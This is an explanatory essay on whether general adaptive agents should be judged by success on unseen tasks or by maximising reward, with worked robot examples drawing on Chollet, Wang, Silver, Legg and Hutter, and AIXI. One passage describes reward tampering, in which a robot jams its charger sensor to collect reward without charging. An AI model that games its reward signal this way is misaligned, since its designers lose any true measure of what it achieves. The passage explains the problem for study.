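# What general adaptive agents should aim at: solving unseen tasks or maximising reward over states of the world

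## What the two targets say

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on an environment and receives observations from it, such as a program playing a video game or a robot in a house. A general adaptive agent should do well in many environments, including ones it has never encountered and ones that change around it. Researchers disagree about what "do well" means.

The two main answers are that the agent should solve tasks it has not seen before, and that it should collect as much reward as it can over time, where reward is a number that scores how things are going. People often conflate the two. For example, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives such agents the objective of maximising rewards "across diverse environments and tasks", which combines parts of both. When written as formulas, the two answers can lead to very different agents.

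### The agent and its environment

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At each time step, the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward.

The world state is the full condition of the environment at a moment. What it includes depends on the agent's job. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that it might be the positions of the dirt and obstacles for a robot vacuum cleaner, and the state of the entire physical universe for an agent operating in the wider world. An observation is the part of the world state that reaches the agent, such as one camera frame. The history is the record of all observations and actions so far.

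The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function that gives a number for each step, and a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" refers to the restriction that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out that this is really a restriction on what counts as a state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

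A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. If the agent can see the state, its policy has the form π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. If it sees only observations, it may need the whole history h, and the policy becomes π(a | h).

### Return from one fixed reward function

In a simple example, a robot moves among three rooms: a store, a workshop and a charging room. One door joins the store to the workshop and another joins the workshop to the charging room. The robot starts in the store at step 0. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the charging room and 0 for every step elsewhere. The charging room is two moves away, so if the robot goes straight there and stays, its rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on forever.

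How good is that? Simply adding up the rewards gives infinity, and it gives infinity just as well for a robot that wanders about for a year before it finds the charger. The usual remedy is to discount. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the return is the discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from the start comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot misses the first two steps, so its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it dawdles for one step on the way, it gets 7.29. If it never leaves the store, it gets 0. (Conventions differ on the numbering. Here, as in Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at step 0 carries full weight. Sutton and Barto number rewards from 1, and a sum that starts there would put the same "first reward at step 2" at 9.0.)

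The first target is the expected return, where E stands for the average over chance events in the environment and in the policy:

J₁(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

There is one environment and one reward function, and the best agent has the policy that maximises J₁. In the three rooms, that agent goes to the charger and stays there, scoring 8.1, the highest any policy can achieve. Its score doesn't depend on whether it could find the store again if asked.

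Although the example has only three rooms, the formula allows its one environment to be as large and changeable as the real world, where an agent would keep running into situations unlike its past. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to David Silver and his co-authors' defence of reward maximisation, says that they understand generalisation as coping with such situations. The reply accepts that reward can teach an agent to cope with new states, but it considers new tasks harder, because an agent that has seen only one reward signal has "no basis for adapting its behaviour" if that signal changes a great deal.

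### Success on tasks the agent has not seen

Under different rules, the robot acts in episodes, each starting back in the store. At the start of an episode, somebody names one of the three rooms at random. A door joins each pair of rooms, and in each episode two of the three doors, picked at random, are open. The robot hears the name, but it cannot tell whether a door is open until it tries it, and trying a shut door uses up an action. It succeeds if it is in the named room when its budget of actions runs out.

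A task, then, is a goal set in a particular environment, with a budget and a test of success. Three names and three arrangements of doors make nine tasks. The task distribution is that range of tasks with a weight on each, here one ninth. The second target is the expected rate of success:

J₂(π) = Σ q(T) × Pr(π succeeds on T within its budget)

The sum is over the tasks T that the agent did not meet in training, and q(T) is the weight of each task, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

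Suppose first that the test covers all nine tasks. The policy "always go to the charger", which was perfect before, now succeeds on only a third of them, even if the robot always finds the charger. Every policy that ignores the name has the same success rate, because the name matches the room where the robot ends up one time in three. The 8.1 robot therefore does no better on this test than a robot that never leaves the store.

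The robot needs a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which takes the goal g as an input so that one agent can pursue many goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) traces the idea to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. A mechanical test usually determines whether the agent has reached the goal. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robot control, the reward is 1 when the relevant features of the state lie within a set distance of the goal, and 0 otherwise.

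The robot needs more than the name, because the doors move. *General agents contain world models* (2025) separates generalising to new goals from adapting to new environments, and the robot has to do both. Adapting to new environments requires memory. When the doors stayed put, the robot only needed to know which room it was in to choose a move. Now the right move from the store depends on which doors it has already found shut. So the policy has to take in the history as well as the goal, π(a | h, g), which is the form Zhu gives the policy of a generalist agent.

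The success rate also depends on the action budget. If the name is "charging room", the robot should try the direct door first, which is open two times in three and gets it there in one action. If that door is shut, the other two must be open, so the robot can go through the workshop and arrive after three actions in total. The same reasoning applies if the name is "workshop", and if it is "store" the robot can stay where it is. With a budget of three actions, this policy succeeds every time. With two, it fails whenever the direct door it needs is shut, which happens on two tasks in nine. Its success rate is then 7/9, or about 78%, and no policy does better.

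If the robot gets one unscored episode to try the doors, and the doors then stay the same, two actions are enough for any name. Beck and colleagues allow for unscored episodes in their objective for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. The agent gets a trial of several episodes on each task, and the designer decides how many of the early ones go unscored. Leaving them unscored encourages riskier exploration. Their example is a robot chef that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly find its way around a customer's.

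Here are three robots under both targets, with a budget of three actions for the second:

| Robot | Average return in the original rooms | Success over the nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the charger, whatever the name | 8.1 | 1/3 |
| Goes to the named room | 2.7 | 1 |
| Never leaves the store | 0 | 1/3 |

The 2.7 is the obedient robot's average reward when it is back in the original rooms, has learned the doors and hears a random room name at the start, but is rewarded only for charging. A third of the time the name is "charging room" and it collects 8.1. Otherwise it collects nothing. Because it goes to whichever room is named, it is a poor agent by the first target and a perfect one by the second. Rewarding it for standing in the named room instead would remove much of the conflict, which is why some people suspect that the two targets are the same.

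The phrase "not seen in training" means little when there are only nine tasks, since a robot could practise on eight and have almost nothing left to work out for the ninth. Researchers therefore use large families of tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the problem by a family of tasks, a training set and a testing set, and scores the agent by its expected return on the testing set. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels.

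Researchers differ on how new an unseen task must be, and an agent could do very well by one standard and badly by another. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) requires that the training and testing sets have no task in common, but takes both from the same distribution. *METTA* (2026), a method for meta-reinforcement learning, also keeps to one distribution. The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games, made the private test games deliberately unlike the public ones. They do not tell the agent the goal of a game, so it has to work that out, and they stop it once it has used five times as many actions as the median human.

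### Three things called reward

So far "reward" has meant a number that arrives when the robot is in the charging room, but that number could depend on the robot's actual location or on a sensor reading. Suppose it comes from a sensor that detects the charger, and the robot can jam the sensor in one action so that it reads "charging" for ever. If the robot does this immediately and stays in the store, its rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, for a return of 9.0. If it goes to the charger without jamming the sensor, its return is 8.1.

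Is the jamming robot doing better? If reward is the signal received, yes. If reward is a function of the world state, the robot is in the store, the store is worth 0, and it has achieved nothing. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the two agents side by side for the case of a single action a:

Signal: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

World state: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

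The first agent weights each reward r by the probability of receiving it. The second weights the value u(s) of each state s by the probability that the state comes about, and the reward signal does not appear in its formula. This agent doesn't need to observe the value it pursues; it needs only beliefs about the state of the world and a function u that someone has supplied. In the chess example, the first agent could meet its target by making its sensors report a win, while the second has to win on the board.

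This is easy to miss in the usual notation. A reward function in a Markov decision process looks like a function of the state, and the agent is assumed to receive exactly the reward that the function assigns to that state. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat reward as computed outside the agent, in a way the agent cannot change arbitrarily. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption that the two rewards match, so they have to distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designer intended.

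Reward can also depend on the whole history. Suppose the owner wants the robot to charge only after it has checked the workshop. Once the doors can move, two robots may be in the same charging room when only one has visited the workshop. A reward that depends only on the latest state, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) calls a Markov reward, would be the same for both robots unless someone adds the past visit to the state. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) goes further and defines a goal as a preference over distributions of whole sequences of actions and observations. For example, someone walking to the park may not care which route she takes unless she also wants to get a coffee on the way.

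A history contains only what the agent saw and did, so it is not a world state either. But it does include the act of jamming the sensor, so a reward function based on history could assign no reward to what followed. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, allows that reward could in principle be any function of history, but computing it from an ever-growing record becomes impractical, and designers normally use a summary.

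There are four positions on what a general adaptive agent is for: solving unseen tasks, maximising a reward signal, maximising reward over world states, and adapting without end, with no final solution. Their proponents disagree about whether every task can be rewritten as a reward and every reward as a task, whether a good agent ever finishes learning, who should choose the tasks or the values, and how much harm a wrong choice does.

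## The case for solving unseen tasks

The best-known case for judging an agent by unseen tasks is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), whose argument begins with chess. In the 1970s many people thought a machine would need planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because humans need them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using search and built-in chess knowledge. Neither the program nor what its engineers learned by building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

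### Buying skill

Chollet argues that anyone with enough resources can buy skill at a task they know in advance, either by paying engineers to build in the knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by paying for data.

More data can make a program more skilled without making it generalise further. For example, a program could store situations from a video game, each with a good action, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. It would play badly with few examples, and as well as anyone could want with enough to cover the game densely. It would still generalise only to situations that closely resemble the stored ones.

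Chollet thinks something like this happened with OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found reliable ways to beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet accepts that skill at chess is the right measure for a machine meant only to play chess. He objects to treating skill at a fixed task as a sign of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities she can also use elsewhere, but this inference fails for a machine that gained its skill in another way.

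### Chollet's measure

What should researchers measure instead? Chollet proposes the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. For the case where the system must reach a set level of skill, his formula amounts to this:

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The scope is the set of tasks that count. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value that someone places on solving it. C is a curriculum, the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through while it learns. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to θ, each weighted by its probability, so a system that reaches θ only some of the time scores lower.

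The remaining terms are all fractions of one quantity, the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- **Priors** are the part of that program that the system already contains when training starts. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that each training step offers and that the system doesn't yet have, added up over the steps. If the system fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, it counts again.
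- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part of the program that would still be missing if one had the system as it started plus the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest thing that worked in training also works in the test.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the test point correctly.

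Suppose two robots learn to navigate a new building, and both eventually succeed on 90% of trips, so θ is 0.9. Let ω be 1, and assume both robots are certain to reach that level. Each starts with 0.2 of the solution, and the difficulty for each is 0.6. Each practice trip offers information equal to 0.04 of the solution. The quick robot absorbs it at once and needs 10 trips, while the slow robot has to see most things several times and needs 35. A third robot arrives with the floor plan loaded, which is 0.9 of the solution. At most 0.1 can be missing, so the difficulty for it is at most 0.1.

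| Robot | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Slow | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Has the floor plan | 0.9 | at most 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.09 |

A test of skill would rank the three robots equal. The owner of this building might rightly prefer the one with the floor plan. The score matters to someone who will send the robot into unmapped buildings.

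Nobody can compute such scores for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program that does a job. Chollet suggests using a computable approximation, and in practice he offers a benchmark, ARC. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles with about three worked examples each, and its designers keep some puzzles private so that developers cannot prepare for them. Even so, training data could still raise scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, reported that the reasoning of the leading models of 2025 still depended on how well their training data covered a subject, and that this led to new forms of benchmark contamination. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the simpler concern that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. The concern is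 fair, but it applies more to ARC than to the formula, which can cover any range of tasks.

### Adaptation as an attempt

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, also thinks that a list of solved problems is the wrong test of intelligence. He points out that people tend to stop regarding a problem as a test of intelligence once a computer can solve it. They also don't consider trying every possibility intelligent, even when it works perfectly. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

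Wang uses "insufficient" to mean more than "limited". The system has finite processing power, and new tasks can arrive at any moment, with their own time limits and on any subject. A system with merely limited resources could cope by accepting only the tasks it can do, but Wang rules out that option.

In Wang's sense, a system adapts when it tries to adjust based on its past experience, even if the adjustment doesn't help. Suppose a robot learns which doors are usually open, and overnight somebody changes all the locks. The next day its habits make it slower than a robot that tries doors at random, but it has still adapted. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program. He grants that a fixed ability is often simpler and more efficient in an environment that hardly changes, and that nothing works in one that changes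 unpredictably, so intelligence is useful in environments between these extremes.

If success plays no part in the definition, we can't use the definition to tell which of two adapting agents is better, which is the main purpose of a research target. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would also fit how people talk about clever animals and human experts. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, another statement of the same view, partly does this by defining intelligence as an ability to achieve goals under the same shortages.

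### Adaptation without generality

The newest proposal comes from *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. A system has Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence if it can adapt to outdo humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

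In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues keep the idea of adaptation but drop the word "general". People usually offer themselves as the example of a general intelligence, and the researchers think this is flattery. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers play far better than he does, and such a program isn't hard to write. They think humans are specialists in the tasks evolution selected for and don't notice their own blind spots.

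Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no human has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they do have. The reply seems right for the purpose of choosing a target, because what an agent could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant when its resources are limited.

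The paper's other argument against generality is weaker. It claims that an agent that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. This is a good argument against preparing for every task in advance, but an agent that learns on demand uses its energy only on the tasks it gets, and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is supposed to learn on demand. The paper also accepts that a single system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. That seems to leave little of the case against generality, especially since "any task humans can do" is already a very broad scope.

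Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his calling it general and to his advice that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. Speed and efficiency can also favour different agents. Suppose one robot learns from ten million simulated trips overnight, while another takes a week but needs only ten real trips. The first is faster, but Chollet's measure would probably favour the second, because it counts the knowledge that went into the simulator as priors and the practice as experience. Chollet does mention that time could be added as another kind of efficiency. Wang would want to know how each robot copes with an unfamiliar job that it has ten minutes to do, and he wouldn't require either to succeed.

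Chen, Wang and Chollet all propose definitions of intelligence to point research in a useful direction, rather than to state a fact. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in asking whether a definition is satisfactory, not whether it is true. Wang takes the same approach, and Chollet says that he isn't offering the one true definition.

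### Users supply the goals

Another argument is practical and doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence. Most people who use an agent won't have built it. A household robot or a personal assistant will get requests that its developers never thought of, in homes and offices they have never seen. The developers can't write a reward function for each request beforehand, so the agent has to be able to take on goals it was not built with. Chollet similarly says that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure if people need to repurpose a system without further engineering. Wang's definition requires an intelligent system to deal reasonably with whatever someone tells it or asks it to do.

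*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the requirement an axiom. A fixed procedure translates each goal into a task, and the agent must succeed on a large enough share of the goals without being reprogrammed for particular tasks. If the agent has to ask what the user meant, its questions count against its budget.

The argument is strong for assistants and weaker for an agent that has to run for years without instructions. Somebody still has to choose the goals, and success at other people's goals doesn't show that an agent can choose sensible ones itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. That is fine for a tool, but people who expect a general agent to find its own work will think the definition is incomplete.

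### Which unseen tasks?

The main objection to this position is that "does well on unseen tasks" means nothing until someone specifies the tasks and their weights. The robot that always went to the charger had a success rate of one third because it succeeded on three of its nine tasks and each task had a weight of one ninth. If the tasks that name the charging room had 99% of the weight, the same robot would succeed 99% of the time.

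Majumdar gives a short proof that whether an agent counts as general depends on how the tasks are weighted. Any agent that does better on some tasks than on others will count as general if all the weight is on a task it does well, and will fail if all the weight is on a task it does badly. The statement "this agent is general" therefore has no defined truth value until the weights are specified.

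He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task weights can change whether an agent meets the standard, but his proof doesn't show this. If the standard allows failure on 5% of tasks, the proof works by moving more than 5% of the weight onto a task that the agent fails. A tiny change can disqualify an agent that only just meets the standard, but not one that exceeds it comfortably.

Majumdar considers doing without weights by scoring each agent on its worst task, but rejects this because a single task designed to defeat the agent would then determine its whole score. The other obvious way to avoid choosing weights is to give every possible task the same weight, which is the case the no-free-lunch theorem addresses.

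In the version that Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove, a learner sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the labels of the rest. With two possible labels, every learner gets half of its guesses wrong on average, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the items. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with four doors. It has found doors 1 and 2 open, and must predict doors 3 and 4. There are four possible cases, and the table gives the number of correct predictions for three robots:

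| Doors 3 and 4 are really | Predicts open, open | Predicts shut, shut | Predicts open, shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, open | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| open, shut | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| shut, open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| shut, shut | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

With equal weights, what a robot has seen carries no information about what it hasn't seen. The robot that expects new doors to behave like the ones it has tried therefore does no better than the robot that expects the opposite, and this would still be true if both had tried a thousand doors first.

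Unequal weights change this. If the top row has a weight of 70% and the others have 10% each, the three robots score 1.6, 0.4 and 1.0. Each score is the sum of the numbers in the robot's column, each multiplied by the weight of its row. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) centres on this calculation, called an inner product. A learner's performance depends on how well its strengths line up with the weights. Some unequal weights still produce a tie. If the top and bottom rows have 50% each, all three robots score 1 again. Lattimore and Hutter mention that symmetrical weights can have this effect.

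So the theorem shows that equal weights are a hopeless choice, not that general agents are impossible. Lattimore and Hutter remark that, under equal weights, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

The theorem does not favour specialists either, although Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue for specialisation. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes a general-purpose classifier that does moderately well on every kind of problem, and its average over all problems is the same as every other classifier's. A specialist has a better average only when the problems it specialises in are given more weight. Measuring speed of learning does not remove the need for weights, because when all problems are weighted equally there is nothing to learn. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence therefore needs task weights as much as the definitions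 it is meant to replace do.

### What the replies cost

Chollet accepts the theorem and thinks that aiming at general intelligence in an absolute sense is unsound. He rejects the single universal scale that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed, and argues that researchers should limit their aim to the tasks that matter to humans, who are specialists themselves. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

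This reply has the advantage that researchers can test humans. But it leaves out work that people can't do and would like done, as Goldfeder and colleagues complain. It also leaves most of the weighting of tasks undecided, because human abilities vary with culture, schooling and tools, and, as Majumdar points out, there is no standard distribution of human tasks to copy.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that have utility, whether or not humans can do them. This puts work that people can't do back in the count, but they don't define utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, then leave the choice to others as largely separate from their argument. But the choice affects the argument, because a system that adapts quickly to profitable tasks may be slow at tasks that matter to people with no money. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*,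 find a similar gap in another well-known proposal, which grades systems by performance and generality without settling which tasks should count.

A more mathematical reply is to give simple problems more weight than complicated ones, where a problem is simple if a short program can describe its answers. Lattimore and Hutter show that, with this weighting, some learner does better than guessing. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the weights exactly, that the guaranteed advantage may be very small, and that for small problems the weights depend heavily on the choice of programming language.

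Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that real problems do tend to be simple. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks generalised well, although the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share enough structure for one learner to serve many fields. Goldfeder and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. The result supports trying to build a broad learner, but it doesn't settle what that learner should be good at, because a simple problem is not necessarily an important one.

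The practical argument suggests another way to weight tasks, by how often users request them. Companies could measure this and avoid much of the philosophical debate about how to set the weights. However, people mostly ask for what they think an agent can already do, and a very rare request may be the most important one.

Wang's definition doesn't include success, so it needs no weights. Under it, the robot that predicts "open, open" has adapted even if both doors turn out to be shut. Anyone who cares about success has to choose a value of Chollet's ω for each task, according to how much that task matters, and the theorem doesn't show how to choose it.

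## The case for maximising a reward signal

People who favour maximising reward give the agent one number to increase instead of a weighted list of tasks. The abilities the agent needs then depend on the world it is in.

### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis comes from Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook. It is the claim that anything people would call a goal or a purpose can be "well thought of as" maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, and Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) also credit Michael Littman in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

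In the reward hypothesis, "scalar" means the reward is one number, not a list. "Received" means the number reaches the agent from outside, so the hypothesis concerns a signal, not the value of world states. "Cumulative sum" means only the total counts, so without discounting it makes no difference whether a robot earns 5 points today or tomorrow. "Expected value" means an even chance of 0 or 10 is as good as a certain 5.

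The phrase "well thought of as" is looser, so a person or animal doesn't need to have a number in its head for the hypothesis to hold. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, his notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, reports a similarly loose view of goals: a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. Whether a thermostat has a goal would then depend partly on the observer.

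Someone could accept the reward hypothesis and still believe that nobody will ever write down the reward for bringing up a child well. The hypothesis doesn't imply that any particular reward is worth maximising, or that an agent that maximises one will become intelligent. It may also be false, since it holds only for preferences that obey certain axioms. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* describes kinds of task, such as risk-averse ones, that no single reward based on the latest state can express.

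### One reward in a rich world

Sutton and three other DeepMind researchers later went further in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), proposing that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The reward hypothesis is about whether goals can take the form of rewards, whereas this claim is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing any such goal.

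Proponents of reward maximisation think that an agent rewarded for something else entirely would learn to talk because talking helps it earn that reward. A designer could also get an agent to talk by rewarding it for every correct sentence, but their claim doesn't rely on such a reward.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person checks now and then. Several abilities help the robot maximise this reward, though none of them was set as a goal. It needs perception to tell a dirty fork from a clean one in clutter and glare, and memory to keep track of where the forks are. Language helps it predict the next mess from the family's conversation, and social skill helps it persuade the children to be tidier. It also has to generalise, because the kitchen is never in quite the same state twice.

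Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, talk people into helping, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually build a corporation. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may depend little on which reward the designer picks.

So far the argument shows only that these abilities would be useful, not where they come from. A person born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and ice, while a person born in Africa may need to know about lions and savannah. No brain has room for what every possible life might require, so an agent has to learn what its own life requires. There are exceptions, such as a new-born gazelle that may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn anything. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful agent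 learning by trial and error in a rich environment would in practice acquire these abilities, but they don't guarantee how much experience it would need.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by maximising a reward. The reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had mostly treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned them together and discovered new openings, and the same method worked for chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

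The argument is convincing about the best possible agent, but less so about one that has to learn. A robot that gets a kitchen as clean as possible must do whatever that takes. But to discover that talking to children reduces mess, a robot may have to talk to them badly for a long time while the kitchen gets no cleaner, and it could easily settle for scrubbing instead.

It is also unclear what makes an environment rich. Bacteria live in the same natural world as squirrels and reproduce very successfully without language or much planning. Silver and colleagues can reply that they count an agent's body as part of its environment, so a bacterium's environment is much poorer than a squirrel's. But then we need a way to tell how rich an environment is without looking at the abilities it produced, and they don't provide one.

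Other critics doubt the evidence. A critique on downes.ca accuses Silver and colleagues of confirmation bias, because they collect cases that fit their hypothesis without considering other explanations, and of overlooking the assumptions built into their models. This seems fair at least for AlphaZero, which started with the rules of the game and a search method, neither of which came from the reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, calls the hypothesis a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit, and traces it to economists' picture of humans as self-interested calculators and to a radical version of behaviourism. But an idea's origins don't show that it is wrong, and Silver and colleagues had already distinguished their view from behaviourism, since a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state.

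### Reward across every environment

With only one environment, nobody has to choose weights for tasks, but an agent's success there may be weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) instead scores an agent across every environment that a computer could simulate. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

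Reward gives an agent a way to find out what its goal is. If the designer builds the goal in, the agent has only that one. Explaining the goal in words would rule out agents that don't understand language, and it doesn't work well even with dogs. Legg and Hutter therefore add a channel that carries one number, which indicates how good the agent's situation is. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get reward, but each environment can give reward for something different.

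Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum is over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which is one environment with a small weight.

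Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers continues with 58. Agents that make the simpler guess should, on average, score better. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

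Suppose only two environments matter. In building A, the charger is always in the same room, and in building B it moves according to a rule. A has complexity 3 and B has complexity 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Robot X gets a reward of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and robot Y gets 0.5 in both. X's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116, and Y's is 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.078.

A different reference machine could reverse the complexities. On a machine with a built-in instruction for moving the charger, describing B might take 3 bits and describing A might take 5.

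| Robot | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score with A = 3, B = 5 | Score with A = 5, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

Neither robot has changed, but Y is now the more intelligent of the two.

Legg and Hutter correctly say that complexity is nearly independent of the reference machine. One machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the translator's length, which they expect to be small for any reasonable machine. However, adding a fixed number of bits changes a weight by a fixed factor. The columns of the table differ by only two bits, which changes a weight by a factor of four.

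### AIXI and the dogmatic robot

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops any program whose predictions turn out to be wrong. It then considers every possible future under the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, using the programs' weights. No computer can do this exactly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

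AIXI might still be the ideal that real agents should approximate, but there is a different AIXI for each reference machine, and some of them behave terribly. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has any evidence.

For example, suppose a robot is in the store, two rooms away from a charger, and its long-run reward ranges from 0 to 1. It expects 0.2 if it stays in the store for ever. Its prior gives about 91% of its weight to a world that looks normal while the robot stays there, but in which leaving means a reward of 0 from then on. The remaining 9% goes to the usual mixture of environments. The robot stays because it can expect at most 0.09 if it leaves, even if everything outside the store is perfect.

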